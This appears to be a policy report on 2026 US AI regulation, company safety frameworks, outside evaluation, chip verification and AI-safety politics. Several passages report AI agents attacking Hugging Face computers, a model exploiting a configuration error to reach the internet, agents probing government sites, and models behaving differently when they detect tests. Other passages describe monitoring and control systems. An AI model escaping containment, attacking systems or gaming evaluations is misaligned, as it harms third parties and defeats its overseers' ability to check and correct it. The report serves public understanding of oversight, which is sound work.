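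President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary federal system for vetting advanced models (Buchanan, *AI Legislative Status*). A month earlier, Hatheway (2026) had objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

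Three bills would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
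| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, liability, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer and the first bill to deal directly with AI that improves itself. It would let officials require a minimum of human oversight and, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time given how fast models are improving. Other lawmakers want simpler prohibitions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September for a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*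 (2026).

The point at which the government may step in matters as much as who runs the tests. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, let the commerce secretary restrict a developer whose actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Imminence is hard to prove, because biologists may establish that a model could help somebody make a pathogen without knowing of anyone about to try. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe was close.

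Anthropic's own draft bill would limit the government's power to suspend a model even more. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The model would have to pose an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

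Such limits have a reasonable defence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, also thinks the draft is too weak. But he points out that the powers it cuts back, to write rules and to order an emergency shutdown, are the ones a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Anthropic has reason to worry, since the administration barred it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June. Fear of abuse supports a quick appeal to a judge, but it does not explain why the judge should have to wait until the danger is imminent.

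### Congress and the states

For about a year, the main federal question was whether to override state AI laws. The White House issued an executive order against such laws in December 2025. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would stop states from regulating how companies build AI models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it, and would leave states free to regulate how people use AI.

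Representative Erin Houchin, one of the draft's sponsors, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the US to fall behind China (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that states had been the backstop for two decades while Congress stalled (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). So far, only three state laws cover frontier models, and they share a compute threshold and many of the same duties. Houchin's complaint has more force for AI law in general, where states have passed rules on subjects from watermarks to training data.

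State AI laws remain in force until Congress overrides them, and none of the three leading bills would now override stronger ones. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* attributes this to Illinois passing a tougher law while opponents of regulation held up a federal one, which gave safety campaigners less reason to accept a weak deal. However, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state laws while giving AI companies a duty of care. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws.

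### Liability

Liability law applies after harm has occurred, when a victim sues. The prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to be careful, and no official has to work out which precautions they need. Under negligence, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability a developer may have to pay even if it was careful.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would allow both kinds of claim. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) lists physical injury, financial loss, damage to reputation and psychological anguish among the harms the draft covers, which brings the draft closer to the all-harms definition than any of the frontier bills. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging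 Face's case against OpenAI would fit that description well.

Liability is limited as a deterrent because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, and a profitable product could easily be worth that. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, though no insurer could cover a catastrophe of that size. Victims may also struggle to prove which model harmed them, and the RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

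### Export controls

Under export controls, anyone sending a listed technology abroad needs permission from the government, which checks who the buyer is. This is the clearest example of the security definition, because the controls depend on who gets the technology, not on whether it works safely.

Controls on advanced chips cannot work well without good checks on where the chips end up. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about the diversion.

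Export controls can also apply to models. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic halted access to two models because of American export restrictions. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access resumed the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The United States had no law that required approval before a company released a model, but officials used a trade power to stop two leading models for almost three weeks. People who fear a sudden catastrophe want the government to act that quickly, but the case also makes Bullock's worry about abuse more than theoretical.

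On 16 October China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites and apps, and it exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases. It would therefore do little to keep a dangerous Chinese model away from foreigners once its developer had published the weights.

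### Agreements between states

No treaty limits how capable an AI model may be. The Bletchley Declaration was a statement of intent, and the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi covered only nuclear weapons. A treaty of the kind MIRI's governance team has drafted would need a trigger, such as a training run above a certain size. It would also need inspectors whom both sides trusted to count chips, and a way to respond to cheating without starting a war.

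Senator Maria Cantwell made a more modest proposal in October 2026. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that she wants "a secure channel with China", like the Cold War hotline to Moscow, for emergencies in which an AI system fails or escapes control. Her proposal suggests that the two governments had no such line. A hotline would not slow a race, because it would not restrict anyone's research. But if a thousand American AI agents broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, American officials could use it to explain that this was not an attack. It would cost little, and both governments could benefit without trusting each other's promises about AI.

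### Three objections

Most duties in the state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, though companies and their allies often complain about the burden. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law. Transformer takes their support as a sign that compliance won't be onerous, but it may equally mean that the law requires little the two companies weren't already doing.

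Another objection is that AI changes too quickly for any statute. Fathom proposes leaving the testing methods out of the law. The FRONTIER Act would set a public standard of adequately mitigating catastrophic risk and license competing organisations to verify that companies meet it. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved poor. This deals with obsolete tests, but a developer choosing between verifiers has a reason to prefer a lenient one. The threat of losing a licence helps only if officials can recognise bad work before it leads to a disaster.

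Critics also warn that strict rules will drive development abroad, which is mostly wrong for products but a more serious concern for models that a company uses only internally. According to Mondaq, the state laws reach any developer whose models are available to users in those states, so a company that moved to Singapore would still have to comply if it wanted to sell to Californians. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so a laboratory elsewhere could build and run an unreleased model without coming under it. Internal use can still endanger outsiders, as it did when agents working for OpenAI's own researchers attacked Hugging Face.

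### Whether the rules have changed anything

The June suspension is the clearest case of a government rule changing what an AI company did, and it came from export controls, not a safety law.

The evidence that the state laws had an effect is weaker. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework expressly designed to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois, so the laws plainly affected that document. It is less clear whether they affected the company's engineering, because California's legislators had found in 2025 that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. The laws made the promises in these frameworks more uniform and, in California, gave the attorney general a way to enforce them.

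SB 53 was also already law when someone at OpenAI saw an agent reaching the internet in late May 2026 and the tests later resumed. The statute requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use, which is almost exactly what then happened. One failure doesn't prove that the law is useless, but describing a procedure doesn't help if the staff who receive the warning don't understand it.

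## Company rules, outside evaluation and the technical tools of governance

The safety frameworks that state laws require of large developers mostly work the same way. A company describes a level of ability that would make a model dangerous, and its staff test whether each new model has reached that level. If one has, it needs stronger protections, and somebody must have the authority to stop work until they are ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight and conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

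Running the tests is technical work, but deciding who may stop a project is not. A framework needs both.

### Thresholds and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each. OpenAI (2026) applies parts of this document in a framework published to meet legal requirements.

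| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice make a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes one without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Does AI research by itself, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

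Staff begin with automated tests, after deciding what score would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. They test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats even this result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to use a finished model. If the scores leave doubt, experts can investigate further, for example with laboratory studies.

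The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether its protections are adequate. The group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership may reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside testers take part "when available and feasible".

OpenAI requires protections before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold. At the Critical threshold, it also requires them during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified what those protections are. OpenAI itself writes the standard for ending the halt, so the requirement is less strict than it sounds.

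OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It would have to announce the change, remain more careful than the other developer, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This makes some sense, because refusing to answer a question prevents little harm if a rival's model will answer it. But it also means the least careful company can lead others to weaken their rules.

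The July incident exposed a different gap. OpenAI had no threshold that could stop a project over "long-range autonomy" or "undermining safeguards" because it had listed both only as research categories, meaning dangers it was still learning to measure.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI first had to deal with the Critical threshold in August. On the 7th, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached Critical for cybersecurity. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest. A White House official confirmed to Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it would delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

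OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it improved its isolation and monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). The monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the work they check, so a rival without them could do about a fifth more work with the same chips. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August.

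On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

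OpenAI nevertheless judged Astra's protections good enough for release, based partly on a test modelled on the July incident. The test combined the hardest ExploitGym tasks with bait meant to draw a model into attacking the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol took the bait in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what the result meant for the release.

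How closely OpenAI followed its own framework is debatable. It worked out the Critical protections while some of Astra's development continued. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in mid-August it was still planning the update. Still, the delays were expensive, and without a written threshold there would have been no agreed point at which to slow down. Anthropic did not join the pause. It maintained that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

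The next pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access, EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the decision to agents' unexpected probing of government websites. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses.

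OpenAI tightened its isolation from the internet in August, but a model still found a gap in September. The response was better this time, because the monitors raised the alarm and the company stopped. In October it also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

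### Safety cases and reviews

While training was stopped, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls that an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability brings complications that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

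Safety cases are usually about whether to deploy a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, but OpenAI wants to extend the idea to training. This is sensible, since the July agents did their damage during a test.

By November, OpenAI researchers who wanted to run agents had to link each job to an approved safety case. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, the system that enforces this rule across OpenAI's research computers. Each job receives an identity number, and the software running the model checks that number with Control Room whenever the job requests output. If the monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room rejects further requests and the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, the software rejects every request.

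OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The first review deserves at least as much attention as the second, because employees can use a model with access to the internet and company systems before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes both stages.

EconoTimes reported that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement that same month. Under the 2025 framework, that rating requires stronger security but no pause. The framework would require a halt only for a model that can do AI research by itself, and a company would find it hardest to stop then, when its research was speeding up.

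### What outsiders can check

Nearly all of this account of OpenAI's conduct comes from OpenAI. An outside evaluator can check only the parts that the company lets it see.

In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research reported finding several weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. Each had sent one researcher to work for three weeks on OpenAI's premises and devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators saw OpenAI expanding the system during their visit, but they did not verify the company's later repairs.

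On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators may get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and the staff responsible. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

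Apollo Research may have the most ambitious job. Six of its staff will spend four months testing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. They will check whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether hard tests can provoke it, whether it has already happened in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each question needs separate evidence, because a model that has never tried to deceive anyone may not have had a good opportunity.

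Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but cannot object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

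Payment can also affect an evaluator's independence. METR has historically relied on donations and has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to models and computing credits. OpenAI supplies the tools and computing power for Apollo's tests. Developers will presumably pay the auditors whom the White House wants them to hire by 31 December, much as companies pay their financial auditors. Even an unpaid evaluator needs an invitation from the company, which can decline to invite it back if it dislikes the findings.

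The government institutes are publicly funded, but their agreements with developers are voluntary, so they depend on invitations too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American centre got early access in 2025 to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The centre's testers found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, and an attacker could have used it to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the problem, so a voluntary agreement can still make a product safer when the company wants to cooperate.

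A court can force an unwilling company to hand over documents, which an evaluator cannot do. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general counts as 80 incidents involving a loss of control.

### The dismissals

Evaluators also rely on employees to explain what they are looking at. In early October OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the July incident.

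OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator.

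The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI gave him no written explanation and told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says he believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni denies leaking intellectual property, and the three researchers write in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

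OpenAI gave no details that would let an outsider decide between these accounts. If OpenAI's account is right, the company had grounds to act, since evaluators cannot expect deep access to a company that fears leaks. But employees who don't know what the three did wrong have a reason to say as little as possible to the next evaluator.

### A field between the two kinds of work

Some of these difficulties are research problems. For example, researchers might be able to design software that lets an evaluator examine a model without being able to copy it. Work of this kind is called technical AI governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines it as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI by helping officials see where they need to act, compare the options and enforce what they choose.

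Reuel and colleagues organise the field by targets and capacities. Targets are the things somebody might want to govern: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment. Capacities are what people need to be able to do to govern them. Here they are with examples from 2026.

| Capacity | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Finding out what a system can do and what harm might follow | Testing whether Astra can attack a browser |
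| Access | Letting outsiders examine a system without exposing secrets | Giving Apollo unreleased models |
| Verification | Checking whether a claim is true | Confirming what a data centre's chips did |
| Security | Preventing theft and tampering | Encrypting a model's weights |
| Operationalisation | Turning a general aim into a precise requirement | Defining "Critical" hacking ability |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following changes across the industry | Tracking incidents at many companies |

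Each combination of a capacity and a target raises its own problems. Most proposals for an AI treaty depend on one of these combinations, verification applied to computing power.

### Checking what chips are doing

Suppose several countries agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that a limit like this can apply to the total number of operations or to the number per second. Inspectors would have to watch both. If a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach the limit, and 100,000 chips would take about 29. The inspectors would need to know how many chips there are, where they are, who is using them and for what.

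Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine methods that could be ready in about a year for checking where chips are, who is using them and for what purpose. They focus on American export controls but think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

Location is the easiest of these to measure. A trusted computer sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the computer. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy. The method also fails if a smuggler can extract the key and answer from another machine.

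Checking users means finding out whether the companies buying or renting chips are legitimate. Officials, exporters or accredited auditors could do this, and much of the work is ordinary investigation that requires little knowledge of AI.

How chips are used is the hardest thing to check, because the same chips can run a permitted chatbot and later train a forbidden model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a cluster of chips. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, and changing the data would change the code. If the owner later shows an inspector the data, the inspector can use the fingerprint to check that it hasn't been altered. The method doesn't require a processor that both sides trust, which makes it useful between governments that suspect each other's hardware.

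Fingerprints provide only raw evidence. Somebody still has to check that the chips did the work their owner declared and that the agreement permits that work. Fingerprints also do not help with undeclared chips, such as those in a secret data centre, and the fingerprinting proposal leaves that problem to others.

*How to Catch a GPU* considers only specialised AI chips, so it leaves open whether someone could break an agreement using consumer graphics cards. It also examines only whether a method could work technically, not whether companies and governments would tolerate it. An agreement that limited research as well as training would be even harder to check, because a small team with few chips may discover a better algorithm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check such an agreement and acknowledges that publishing these methods could help people evade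 them.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would require owners to switch off their chips when no verification method is good enough, with inspectors or other approved methods confirming that the chips stay off. A shutdown is much easier to verify, since a working data centre draws a lot of power and gives off heat, but it would also stop services that the treaty is meant to allow. With better verification, countries would give up less by joining such a treaty and would find it harder to cheat.

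### Tests and rules

The weaknesses of a test carry over to any rule that depends on it. In December OpenAI warned that a model can pass a safety test and still behave differently in use, partly because more capable models detect signs of an artificial setting and adjust to what developers appear to expect. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина, in *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, reports that the difference can also be reassuring, since models that scored higher on a measure of "metagaming" obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. In either case the score is wrong, and a law or company framework that relies on it will stop safe models or let unsafe ones through, however carefully it is drafted.

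A test also changes nothing if nobody has to act on the result, and nobody had to act on the warning that OpenAI's staff saw in late May 2026. Most work on treaty verification has the same limitation for now, because there is no treaty to verify. Chip location checks are closer to being useful, because American export controls already restrict where the chips may go.

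## Campaigns, open letters and political money

Campaigners try to make governments and companies act on warnings they could otherwise ignore. They have to make people worry about a danger, turn that worry into pressure on officials, and give those officials a specific demand. Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed. Millions of people may fear AI and still vote based on food prices. A senator who gets 5,000 angry calls about AI can't do much unless the callers want a vote for a particular bill.

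### Insiders and outsiders

AI safety campaigners long preferred insider work, such as briefing officials, drafting bills and taking jobs in government or at AI companies, to organising protests and petitions. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this insider work with President Biden's 2023 executive order, Britain's AI institute, and testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act.

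Outsiders answer that such gains are fragile without public support, as Trump showed by revoking Biden's order. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, also thinks insiders trust the companies too much. De Simone, who used to work on environmental policy, says climate campaigners learned decades ago not to let industry set the narrative.

Insiders worry that nobody can control a mass movement. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects one to adopt crude slogans and unworkable proposals, and to embarrass more careful organisations. Others fear that AI will become a partisan issue, as climate change did in the United States. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, replies in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that involving the public is not very dangerous, and that regulating AI too much would do tiny damage compared with regulating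 it too little. Her second argument will persuade only people who already think a catastrophe is fairly likely.

AI safety protests were small until the summer of 2026. A march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. On 10 April somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat, and PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. One attack is poor evidence about a movement's members, but campaigners who warn that everyone may die can't keep that warning from reaching people who might turn violent.

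### "Pacing the Frontier"

In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of powerful systems for at least six months (*To slow down or not?*, The Straits Times). The companies did not pause. "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had far fewer signatories, but they worked at the AI companies. It had 1,224 signatures at first and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter.

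Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a tally, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, which suggests that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior people signed at much higher rates, so the letter is better evidence of leading researchers' views than of the whole workforce's.

The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Because they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, they won the support of people such as OpenAI's Dean Ball, who doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

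MIRI's Nate Soares called the letter "softpedaling". He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean more incidents like the one at Hugging Face, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous, but defended it as about the strongest wording that so many important people would sign. The demand is also vague enough that a government could easily accept it and then meet it by paying for a few studies.

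### A resignation and an assembly

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew a much wider audience than the letter, which had mainly reached people who follow AI. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade ends. Understanding AI reports that his post had more than 170 million views and that he appeared on CNN, CBS and Fox News. Other researchers had resigned over similar fears in 2024 and in February 2026, with much less effect. The difference was probably due to that summer's incidents, in which the public had watched AI companies lose control of their agents.

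Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. His post is therefore evidence of what insiders believe, not of any particular misconduct.

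Four days later Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators in each leading company, setting common safety standards among democracies, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed that AI development should slow down. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe.

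On 15 September the Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington for nearly 300 people. According to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), Sanders, a socialist senator, and Bannon, a former Trump strategist, spoke one after the other and attacked the same companies. Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to end exchanges of chips and knowledge with China and remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

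Those demands are hard to combine, because a treaty would need inspectors and a lot of shared technical information. An alliance this broad can block a bill that all its members dislike much more easily than it can write one they all support. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States, and said companies should be responsible for policing safety.

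### What the polls measure

Polls asking different questions have found that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly or carefully. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported this before the events of 2026, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which covers an AP-NORC poll, did so afterwards.

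| Poll | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | 8 in 10 favoured careful development to manage risks; 2 in 10 favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | People wanted to slow AI down; very few wanted to stop it completely |
| AP-NORC | Reported 8 October 2026 | US adults | AI is developing "too fast" 64%, "about right" 27%, "too slow" 8% |

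These results support campaigners less than they seem to. Most people in the CBS poll also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, so politicians on either side can cite the poll. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said "too fast". Agreement was wider on the aim, with about 8 in 10 adults saying it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

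These questions don't measure how much AI matters to people compared with other issues. Soon after Coxon resigned, the Democratic pollster David Shor reported that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in a week as in the previous year. It still ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime, in figures that Mowshowitz quotes. Yet 64% of voters told Shor it was at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, so people can evidently believe that and still choose a candidate for other reasons.

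### The November midterms

Voters' clearest verdict was on data centres. In 10 states they voted directly on local restrictions or projects, and opponents won 44 of the 45 votes with complete counts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. The result is very bad for the industry, even though places that hold such votes are also likely to have organised opposition already.

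Local campaigns against data centers are much weaker evidence of concern about AI itself, because they were mostly about noise, the environment and electricity bills. A company that loses a site in Ohio can also build somewhere else.

The effect on congressional races is uncertain. Democrats won control of Congress, but many Democrats ran against both data centres and an unpopular president, so the results alone don't show how much each mattered. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more said the same about corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement.

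Politicians may respond to pressure anyway. *Democrats who oppose AI data centres win key midterm races across US*, an Associated Press report carried by HeadTopics, cites a count by the monitoring project Data Centre Watch in which 32 of 34 winning governors supported stronger regulation or restrictions. One of them, Wisconsin's David Crowley, dropped his opposition to a moratorium on data centres before the election, under pressure from his Republican opponent, who had attacked him for it.

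### The money on each side

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. People in the AI industry provide most of the funding for the largest network on each side.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half the money |
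| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winners among candidates it backed | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The fundraising totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the rest from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The $125 million is the network's own figure for the second half of 2025, but its main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million raised directly, according to HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

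Counting winners is a poor way to measure influence, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. Both networks also spent mainly on primaries. According to an Intercept analysis published five days before the election and cited by HR NEWS, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

It is hard to tell what the money achieved in the best-known primary. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the act. According to a report on Encode's website, Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks made him famous. After OpenAI employees objected, Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

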